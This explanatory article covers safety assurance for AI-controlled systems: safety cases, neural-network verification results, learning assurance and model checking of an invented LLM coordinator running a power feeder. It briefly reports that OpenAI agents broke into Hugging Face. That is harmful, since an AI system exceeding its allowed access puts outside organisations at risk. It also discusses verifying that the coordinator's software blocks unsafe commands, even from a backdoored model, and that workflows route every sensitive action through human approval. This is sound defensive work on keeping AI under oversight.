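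The design has to change. The engineers fit the switch with a mechanical lock whose key comes out only when the switch is open, and the crew leader carries the key. The new case has three subclaims:

- The crew leader opens the switch and removes the key before anyone touches the line. The evidence is the work procedure and a series of observed drills.
- The switch cannot close while the key is out. The evidence is the mechanical drawings and bench tests in which engineers send close commands to the locked switch.
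- The key stays out until everyone has left the line. The evidence is again the procedure and the drills, plus a record that the company has destroyed the spare key.

These guarantee the top claim, and the coordinator no longer appears in the argument. The switch will stay open even if the coordinator loses track of the crew or sends a late command. Restoration is slower, because the coordinator cannot reconnect the stretch until somebody returns the key. This trade-off is easy to accept for this hazard, but it would be harder to accept if the system's safety depended on something only the language model could do.

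The search for defeaters could go on for ever, so Assurance 2.0 needs a stopping rule. Bloomfield and Rushby take theirs, *indefeasibility*, from the theory of knowledge. The people writing an assurance case may stop when they have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may leave a doubt unresolved, such as whether the lock could fail after decades of rust, if they have examined it and consciously accepted it. In a later paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe the standard as being unable to conceive of any new information that would change the judgement.

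That wording exposes a weakness, because a tired or unimaginative team will reach the stopping point sooner than a good one. Part of Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is a *countercase*, in which a different team argues that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier job, since one strong defeater is enough. A countercase should catch many oversights, but if neither team has seen a language model run a feeder, both may overlook the same problems.

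Small doubts also accumulate. If a top claim depends on 20 independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, the confidence that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% each, it is about 82%. A short case like the one with the key depends on fewer claims than a 500-page one, so it leaves less room for doubt to accumulate, whatever notation the longer case uses. More elaborate methods of calculating confidence have a poor record. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Bloomfield and Rushby report that the study showed every one could give implausible results when the proposers' own examples were altered.

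### Criticisms

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the problems she identifies, beginning with confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and a regulator who reads their argument may adopt their outlook instead of challenging it. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

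Other safety engineers doubt that safety cases are especially vulnerable to confirmation bias. In a 2014 mailing-list message, *The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft equipment do not suffer badly from the same bias. Another message to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, mentions companies that present the same cases for the same equipment in civil aviation and under safety-case regimes, and its writer sees no systematic bias in the assessors. These are experienced people's impressions, and people have difficulty noticing their own bias, but they make it plausible that the problem affects any process in which the builder supplies the evidence. A more constructive reply is to challenge the case systematically, as Assurance 2.0 does with defeaters and countercases. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby presented countercases as a new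 idea whose usefulness they had yet to evaluate.

The most damaging example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and he judged it to be essentially a paperwork exercise and virtually worthless as a safety tool. Critics think the method encourages this kind of work. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod in describing a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

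Defenders of safety cases answer that the Nimrod had a bad one, and that a competent one would have found the danger. Haddon-Cave himself wanted people to remember that safety cases "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". This is reasonable, but defenders of any method can blame a failure on poor execution. The Nimrod accident does show that the existence of a safety case, even one that has gone through the official process, is no evidence of safety. It also suggests a practical test of whether writing the case ever changed the design, as it did on the feeder, where it led to a lock.

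Critics also point out there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York, who take the objections seriously, reply that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost. This is a fair defence against someone who wants to replace safety cases with another untested activity, but it isn't evidence that safety cases work. Good evidence would be hard to get, because serious accidents are rare and industries that use safety cases differ from others in many other ways. Civil aviation built its safety record mainly on standards with agreed objectives, so safety cases are not the only way to achieve safety.

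Aircraft accidents indicate that an assurance case could help by making engineers justify their list of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby write that failed verification has not caused any accident of a modern aircraft. They attribute all such failures to requirements that did not deal with the hazards, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not properly addressed the failure of a single sensor. A case that mostly lists completed tests would not address this problem.

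### A model or a deployed system

Safety cases now appear in the policies of leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes. But a safety case for a model has a different top claim from one for a system that contains the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers companies that develop the models but not those that build products on them, so it leaves out a grid company that buys a coordinator.

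The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft because hazards, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, lie in the environment, and software has no environment until somebody installs it. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether the model will write emails or operate a switch, so the developer cannot carry out the hazard analysis for either. The developer can offer general claims about the model, which the builder of a system may use as premises in an assurance case.

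The claims in a model case may not be the ones the builder needs. A typical claim is that the model cannot perform some harmful task, such as a cyberattack. That is useful to the grid company, but the company also needs to know that the model *can* restore supply sensibly, and how it behaves when the work register is wrong. The crew case with the key needs no claim about the model at all. A system case can therefore be strong for a particular hazard even when the model case is weak, and an excellent model case would not have revealed that the mobile network fails in storms.

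*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at York, proposes a Balanced, Integrated and Grounded argument that starts from the whole system. It covers the safe design of the AI component, its safe integration into the system and the system's wider ethical effects, as a co-author explains in the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. For the feeder, the wider effects would include which streets the coordinator reconnects first. A narrow safety case could omit this question, though it might matter most to a household with medical equipment. The York researchers intend the argument to cover frontier models as well.

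In January 2026, Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, published a classification of the claims, arguments and evidence that make up a safety case, and templates for assembling them. They also offer four reusable patterns for situations that older safety cases rarely faced: developers discover a model's abilities only after training, have no agreed right answer to test against, keep changing the model, or must decide whether a risk falls below a threshold.

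The pattern for cases where the right answers are unknown shows what such a template can do. Many AI systems replace people or older systems that nobody formally certified, so engineers argue that the new system is no worse than the old one. The feeder's owner could compare the coordinator's restoration plans with what human operators did in past storms. A template would help the author remember to define the comparison and support it. It would not reveal whether an equal average hides a new type of mistake, as it could if the coordinator's plans were usually better than the operators' but occasionally absurd. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system that evaluates tenders, where a mistake is unlikely to injure anyone.

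OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases even earlier, to the training of models. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it published guidelines on 29 September for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice, but was unsure that it would be enough.

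By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, says that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and from there to outside customers. OpenAI's leaders later proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company, its advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board still make the decisions about OpenAI's own models, so the process is self-assessment rather than certification. The process also concerns what a model might do in training or in general use, so a grid company would still have to write its own case for the feeder.

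### Language models as authors and reviewers

Assurance cases are long and expensive, so people would like language models to write and check them. In the NASA report *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigated whether scientific evidence supports this use. They concluded, as quoted in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, that "much remains to be demonstrated" before language models are fit to produce or assess such arguments in engineering and certification.

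Yu and colleagues tested how well language models review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, built prompts from them, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. The much stronger models released since then would probably score better. However, the study scored reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a high score on all three does not show that the reviewer would have noticed the missing subclaims in the crew case.

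Microsoft already has a generative AI tool for permit applications. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating how well the tool generates safety documents for nuclear facilities.

If a language model suggests defeaters and half of them are nonsense, engineers lose some time. The more serious risk is that it writes a fluent argument with a false premise, which may pass review because it reads well. It therefore seems sensible to use these models first as critics, in addition to human reviewers, and to be much more careful about using them as authors.

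Even a correct case can fail if nobody understands it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that automation may produce coherent documents while engineers and regulators understand less and less of the system, which would repeat the Nimrod's problem faster. He cites a known bias: people think they understand a mechanism until they are asked to explain it step by step. He therefore proposes two additions to a case. An *Understanding Basis* justifies the claim that the people involved understand enough to make their decision. In a *Personal Understanding Statement*, each of them explains their own understanding of the system in a form that others can challenge. For example, the engineer who approves the crew case might have to explain without notes what happens if a crew leader goes home with the key.

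## Showing that a learned component behaves as required

An assurance case that depends on a trained neural network must include evidence about how that network behaves. One kind of evidence is a mathematical proof about the network's outputs. A proof covers every input in a stated region, but only for a property that can be written as a formula. Another kind is learning assurance, which documents how the developers chose the data, trained the network and tested it. Learning assurance is possible for almost any network, but it supports weaker conclusions about what the network will do.

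### Proof by bounds and cases

Let N be the network, X a set of inputs and S the set of safe outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

for every x in X, N(x) is in S.

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a learned component's output lies in a set S for every input x in a set X. It can prove the statement, find a counterexample (an x in X whose output lies outside S), or run out of time. A verifier is *sound* if every statement it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it would always reach an answer given enough time.

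X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single values. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts from the lowest and highest values of each input and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each neuron could produce. Many networks use neurons that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

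Consider a network with two such neurons,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

and the property y ≤ 1.5. The property is true, because y is just the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. As x runs from −1 to 1, so does −x. Each neuron therefore produces something between 0 and 1, and interval bounds give only y ≤ 2. That is correct but too loose to prove the property. The method treats the neurons as independent, although y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

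Splitting the input range at zero solves this. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron produces 0, so y ≤ 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron produces 0, so again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

Tighter bounds can make a split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 never lies below ReLU(z), so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when we add these, leaving y ≤ 1 without a split. But straight-line bounds are not always tight enough. On the same range, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, while the best straight-line bounds give 0.75. A verifier would have to split to prove that the function stays below 0.6.

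Modern verifiers alternate between the two steps. They calculate bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and repeat this on each part. They can split the range of an input or the two cases of a neuron (z positive or z negative). A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases, but many neurons stay in one case throughout X, and good bounds settle large groups of combinations together. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again combined straight-line bounds, calculated on graphics processors, with this kind of splitting.

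### Aircraft that should turn away

The best-known test problem comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its 45 networks each have 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible turn advisories, and the system issues the lowest-scoring one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that extended a standard method for linear inequalities to ReLU neurons, and tested it on ten properties of these networks. The runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

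Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou, another verifier, on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises two results. When two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its own aircraft away. But when an intruder is approaching and is at a set minimum distance, the aircraft does not turn away.

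Simulated flights could easily miss such a case if few of them put the intruder at that distance. A counterexample also gives engineers a specific encounter to replay and perhaps add to the training data. But Marabou could expose the behaviour only because someone had specified that the aircraft should turn away, and no such rule existed for battery wear on the feeder.

### What the tools can handle

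The competition gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit, together called an *instance*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The results for the separate benchmarks imply a total of 2,699 instances, so the tool left 124 unsettled, all about classifying images. It won again in 2026, when it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances on 467 networks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and left 209 unsettled. The organisers had changed the set of instances, so the difference between the two years' totals does not measure progress.

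These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026:

| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
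| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every instance on the largest network, partly because some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. It failed to settle 77 of 200 instances for the vision transformers, which are roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound tightly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, but no other tool proved more than 123, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the regular track. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed most instances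 with counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to notice.

The power-flow networks are the closest to the feeder. They predict settings for a grid, and the properties to be proved include keeping voltages within their limits, to a stated tolerance. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that the changes they allow in electricity demand do not exactly match physical laws, so proving a property of the network does not yet prove it for a grid.

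A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for a claimed proof. In 2025 a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, which put it first on that benchmark. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth, 19 of the 190 counted as wrong. They had introduced this tolerance because different processors round numbers differently, so the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. A proof about the exact mathematical network may therefore not hold for the network that runs on the aircraft's computer.

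In 2026 even α,β-CROWN returned one incorrect result. Vibecheck, which came second, returned none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. That is impressive, but one competition without errors is weak evidence that a verifier can be trusted with a safety-critical proof. The organisers' longer-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that can be checked separately. A certifier would then need to trust only the checker, and it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

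### Robust to small changes

Many of the image properties express *local robustness*. Take an image x₀ that belongs to class c, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x in which each value differs from that of x₀ by at most ε, N assigns x to class c.

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Each of the 3,072 values in an image can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, so one proof covers 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, images that all look the same to a person.

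To meet a requirement such as "detects every pedestrian", a learned component must report a pedestrian in every possible image that shows one. Nobody can precisely define this set of images, which includes people in wheelchairs, people half hidden by vans and people carrying large objects in the rain. Robustness proofs instead cover tiny neighbourhoods around photographs already collected and labelled. Even if every proof succeeds, none covers a pedestrian who resembles nobody in those photographs.

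The competition's object-detection benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used detector. The property holds if, after any small change to a given image, the network still places at least one box that identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances. These proofs cover only small changes to the given images, so they don't show that the network would find the object in a new photograph.

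Robustness and accuracy also do not always go together. The vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, yet the tools proved them robust on many instances. One traffic-sign network is correct on 96% of its German test images, but no tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. A detector that always reports a pedestrian would be perfectly robust and never miss one, but it would make a car brake constantly. The specification therefore has to limit false alarms too.

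Some researchers use changes that are more physically meaningful than altered pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 93 of 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, such as ten micrometres forwards or backwards, a distance a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

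Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. One benchmark does this with a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The generator makes each image from four numbers, which are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two that represent changes in the environment. The combined network therefore has only four inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 instances, which compare the controller with a simpler approximation. Properties of the combined network can refer to positions and angles, which are what engineers care about. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so somebody still has to show that real camera images look like them.

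The problem largely disappears when the network's inputs are the quantities named in the requirement. A rule about aircraft closer than 2,750 metres is easy to formalise because the distance can be calculated from the network's inputs. The feeder could have a small network (also invented) that receives ten voltage readings and must raise an alarm if any exceeds 1.10. If every reading lies between 0.90 and 1.20, the unsafe inputs form ten simple regions, one for each reading that might be too high. A verifier could try to prove that the network raises the alarm for every input in all ten regions.

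An ordinary program could do the same job in one line. Cofer argues that in aviation generally, engineers may be able to rule out unintended behaviour when the inputs are simple, but conventional alternatives already exist for those cases, and the network mainly saves memory or computing time. Learning is most useful for perception, where it is also hardest to verify.

### How far away language models are

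The transformers in the competition have two or three layers. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard operation to make verification easier. A language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 90,000 times larger than the bigger of them. Faster computers might eventually overcome the obstacle of size, but it is not the only one.

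Text creates further problems. Slightly changing a photograph's brightness doesn't change its meaning, but changing "open the switch" to "close the switch" reverses the instruction. Language models also produce their answers piece by piece, with each piece added to the next input, so loose bounds would grow looser at every step. Even a perfect verifier would need a formula for a sensible restoration plan, which nobody has. The developers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, have published early work on bounds for GPT models, but that would address only the calculation of bounds, not the missing formula.

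The sentence benchmark shows what is possible with text today. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the lists into two classes. In one version, the network detects users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers rephrased each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes.

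That figure is difficult to interpret. A box contains many points between the rephrased sentences, so a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The 418 proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. The designers suggest that verified classifiers could serve as filters for larger language systems. On the feeder, such a filter might screen the messages that reach the coordinator, but verifying it would prove nothing about the commands the coordinator issues.

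### Evidence about how a network was made

Where engineers cannot prove that a component behaves as required, they rely more heavily on learning assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept Paper* offers initial guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It covers data quality and completeness, robustness, unintended behaviour, and the balance between models too simple to capture a pattern and models so flexible that they fit noise. It leaves language models and more advanced automation to later issues of the paper, so the feeder's coordinator is outside its scope on both counts.

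EASA is following an industry committee's work on a standard called AS6983. As Cofer outlines it, developers define the operating conditions and the data, train the model and verify it, then implement it on the intended hardware and verify it again. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, describes a similar process. It starts from the hazards of the whole system, derives safety requirements for the learned component, and then covers data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of an argument for the safety case.

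A hypothetical forecaster for the feeder illustrates these steps. This small neural network predicts the starting voltage an hour ahead, and its error must stay within a set limit at least 98% of the time.

**Data requirements.** The developers specify what the data must contain before they collect it. Under AMLAS, the data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Here it should cover every season, storms, and sunny holidays with little demand, and come from correctly calibrated meters. Suppose storms make up 2% of the hours, and the forecaster misses its limit in 30% of storm hours and 0.5% of the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 1.1%. It comfortably meets the overall target despite failing often in storms, when the forecast matters most for the feeder. A balanced data set, with a separate target for storms, would expose this problem.

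The developers record how they chose the type of network, its size and the training settings, and why they stopped training when they did. They use one part of the data to adjust the network and another to compare versions. After many comparisons, the second part is no longer a fair test, because they have kept the versions that happened to do well on it.

**Independent verification.** People outside the development team test the finished network on data that its developers have never seen. This data should cover difficult conditions as well as typical ones. If the testers use a random tenth of the original records, the test will share any gaps in those records.

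**Generalisation and related evidence.** AS6983 links unintended behaviour to generalisation, stability and robustness. *Generalisation* concerns new inputs that lie between the training examples but within the operating conditions. *Stability* concerns whether small input changes around those examples cause large changes in the output, which is close to what the verification competition calls robustness. But in Cofer's outline, *robustness* means behaviour near the edge of the operating conditions, such as at a starting voltage just below 1.02. An assurance case that cites "robustness" without defining it could therefore satisfy the wrong requirement.

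Engineers may have to convert the trained model to run on a smaller computer. They then check that the converted version still has the properties they established for the original, including any that depend on how the hardware rounds numbers.

Good evidence of this kind can rule out many ordinary mistakes, such as data that lack some seasons, mislabelled examples and tests on data the developers had already used. It can also justify an estimate of performance under conditions similar to those in the test data, but it does not show that the network has no unwanted behaviour.

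Suppose the developers train the forecaster twice, with different random starting values, and both versions meet every target. The records of data, training and verification would look almost the same. On a night unlike any in the data, one version might predict 1.02 and the other 1.06, and the developers could not tell from the records which was right. The records carry little weight on this question under the test that Assurance 2.0 applies to evidence, because they would be about as likely whether or not the network had the flaw.

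Engineers can add stronger evidence when a network is simple. In a project with EASA, Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part. The engineers checked data quality statistically, then verified properties of the network, including stability and whether its estimate moves in the expected direction as an input changes. The competition includes networks for the same task. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The counterexamples concern particular properties and ranges, so engineers would have to judge whether each one matters in service.

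Cofer also accepts ordinary mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense data, as grounds to claim that a network has no unintended behaviour. Dense data is realistic only for networks with few inputs. Five inputs with 100 levels each give 10¹⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a million per second could finish them in under three hours. An image with 3,072 values has about 10⁹²⁴ combinations even if each value has only two levels. Dense testing of the five-input network would still leave small gaps between levels, which bounds or mathematical reasoning could cover.

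In 2023 Cofer therefore proposed two starting points for aviation. Networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could support functions up to the most critical level if their developers completed the full learning assurance process and justified the absence of unintended behaviour. Complex networks could not yet meet those objectives, but where a failure would have only minor consequences, he suggested treating the network as a black box, testing it against its requirements and documenting its operating conditions and data. A language model that operates the feeder's switch is too complex for the first approach, and it qualifies for the second only if other parts of the system prevent its mistakes from causing harm.

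## Verifying the coordination logic

The language model that runs the feeder is too complex for today's neural-network verifiers, but it cannot close a switch by itself. Conventional software brings it information and carries out its commands. That software follows a limited set of rules, so engineers can prove properties of it while treating the model's decisions as unknown.

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues used a similar separation in earlier work on autonomous systems such as unmanned aircraft. In their designs, a *rational agent* makes the high-level decisions and conventional controllers carry them out. The agent is a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so a computer can check what it would decide for each combination of beliefs. This check does not show that the beliefs are true. When a language model makes the decisions, nobody can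 analyse it in this way, so engineers verify the software around it instead.

### Every choice the AI could make

*Model checking* automatically searches everything a model of a system can do for a way to break a given rule. The model consists of *states*, which describe the system at one moment, and *transitions*, which are the steps from one state to another. The checker starts at the initial state and follows every possible transition until it finds no new states. If it finds a way to break the rule, it returns the steps as a *counterexample*.

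Suppose the company finds the mechanical lock on the feeder's switch too slow and replaces it with an electronic register, in which the crew signs off after leaving the line. The rule is now "always, the switch closes only if the crew has signed off". *Temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time, makes this precise:

G (close → signed off).

G means "at every moment". The statement "close" is true at the moment the switch closes, and "signed off" is true while a sign-off is in force. Two other common operators are F, which means "now or at some later moment", and U, which means "until".

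Small differences in wording matter. "The switch must not close until the crew has signed off" might become (not close) U (signed off), which restricts only what happens before the first sign-off. If the crew cancels its sign-off and goes back to work, this formula allows the switch to close while they are working.

A small invented model keeps track of three facts: whether a sign-off is in force, whether the coordinator's own record shows one, and whether the switch is closed. This gives 2³ = 8 possible states. At the start, the crew is working, the record is blank and the switch is open. These actions are available:

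- The crew can leave the line and sign off. While the switch is open, it can also cancel the sign-off and return.
- The coordinator can copy the register's current entry into its record. If the record shows a sign-off, it can close the switch. It can also open the switch, which clears the record, or wait.

The model leaves the coordinator's choice of action open and the checker tries every option, so a rule that passes holds whether the coordinator is sensible, confused or has a hidden backdoor. This is feasible because the checker goes through states rather than histories. The feeder has about 10⁴⁷⁶⁸ possible day-long command schedules, but this model, which leaves out the batteries, has only eight states.

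### A sign-off that goes out of date

The rule fails. The shortest counterexample has four steps:

| Step | Sign-off in force | Coordinator's record | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Blank | Open |
| 1. The crew leaves the line and signs off | Yes | Blank | Open |
| 2. The coordinator reads the register | Yes | Signed off | Open |
| 3. The crew cancels the sign-off and returns | No | Signed off | Open |
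| 4. The coordinator closes the switch | No | Signed off | Closed |

A coordinator can follow the protocol at every step and still fail because the information it read has since changed. Khan (2026) calls this failure *stale generation* in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. In Khan's example, an agent that books flights reads the date 14 June from a shared record. While it spends several seconds composing the booking, the traveller changes the date to 21 June, and the agent still books the 14th. Databases have similar problems, but a language model may take seconds or minutes between reading and acting, which leaves more time for the information to change.

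The checker finds the same counterexample even if the coordinator reads the register again just before it closes the switch, because the crew can still return between the last reading and the command. A faster coordinator would make this less likely but not impossible.

Khan studies two repairs that work. One locks the shared data from when an agent reads them until it has acted. The other lets the agent work freely, then checks that what it read is still current and discards the plan if it isn't. In Khan's tests, locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude. Checking at the end added much less overhead, with about 8% more text processed on one type of task. It also suits the feeder better, because a lock would prevent the crew from cancelling its sign-off while the language model was running, perhaps indefinitely if the model stopped responding.

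In the repaired protocol, the software that operates the switch checks the current sign-off and closes the switch in a single step. The register accepts no cancellation during that step, and the crew must wait for the register to confirm a cancellation before touching the line. The coordinator can still send a request to close the switch based on an old record, but the request has no effect unless a sign-off is in force. The checker now reaches five of the eight states. None of the five has the switch closed while the crew is on the line, so the rule holds.

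The proof covers only the model, which has a single crew. If two crews share one sign-off, the first can sign off while the second is still working, and the repaired protocol will close the switch. The engineers would have to add a separate sign-off for each crew and run the check again.

Khan formalised four kinds of failure in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. The TLA+ model checker found a counterexample for each with two agents, at most two items of shared data and at most four operations. Khan then used Verus, which proves properties of programs written in Rust, to show that software for detecting the four failures reports exactly the cases the specifications describe. In tests with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three types of task. Khan had designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce such results, so the figures show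 that the problem can occur with real models but not how common it is.

Khan's proofs assume that an AI always gives the same output for the same input, but deployed language models generally don't. The feeder rule doesn't depend on this assumption because it concerns only the sign-off and the switch.

### Human approval as a checkable rule

Developers often build AI agents with frameworks that represent the work as a graph, in which each node is a step and each arrow leads to a possible next step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly et al., 2026) describes a tool that extracts these graphs from four such frameworks and checks them before anyone runs the agents. Where an AI chooses the next step, the tool follows every arrow, so it can raise false alarms about paths the AI would never take. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

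Their work separates two rules that are easy to confuse. One requires the graph to contain a human step somewhere. The stricter one requires every path to a sensitive action to pass through a human step. The stricter rule is easy to check. The tool deletes all the human steps and searches again from the start. If it can still reach the sensitive action, some path avoids approval. On the feeder, this check would expose a shortcut that somebody had added for storms and that let the coordinator's plan reach the switch without going through an operator.

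Even the stricter rule is too weak for some purposes. Suppose an operator approves closing the switch, and the workflow later loops back and closes it again without a new approval. The check still succeeds, because every path from the start has passed through a human step. The rule has to require a new approval for each closing, which engineers can express in temporal logic.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 steps each. Five had structural defects, such as a step that leads nowhere, and ten had no human step. Because the team wrote the workflows itself and included typical mistakes, these figures do not estimate how often real workflows are defective. By checking every path, the tool found that one workflow could skip the review of a drafted email, which ten random runs had missed. The structural checks took only about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph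 with 5,000 nodes.

A successful check could mislead in two ways. In one of the frameworks, the tool recognises a human step by looking for "human" in its name, so the result can depend on what a programmer named the step. The rule itself may also be wrong. Xavier and colleagues give a sample rule named "deploy approval" that, as printed, requires approval to come after deployment. The equivalent rule on the feeder would let the coordinator close the switch before asking the crew.

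### Agents that wait for one another

A *deadlock* occurs when each part of a system waits for another and none can continue. Suppose the register lists a crew only after the coordinator confirms that the switch is open, and the coordinator opens the switch only after the register lists the crew. The crew never starts work, so nobody gets hurt but the line stays broken.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) prevents deadlocks by having the developer write one program for the whole group, in which every message has a sender and a receiver. Software then derives a separate program for each participant. A message sequence chart shows each participant as a vertical line and each message as an arrow from one line to another. AI calls, tools and human decisions appear as boxes with unpredictable results.

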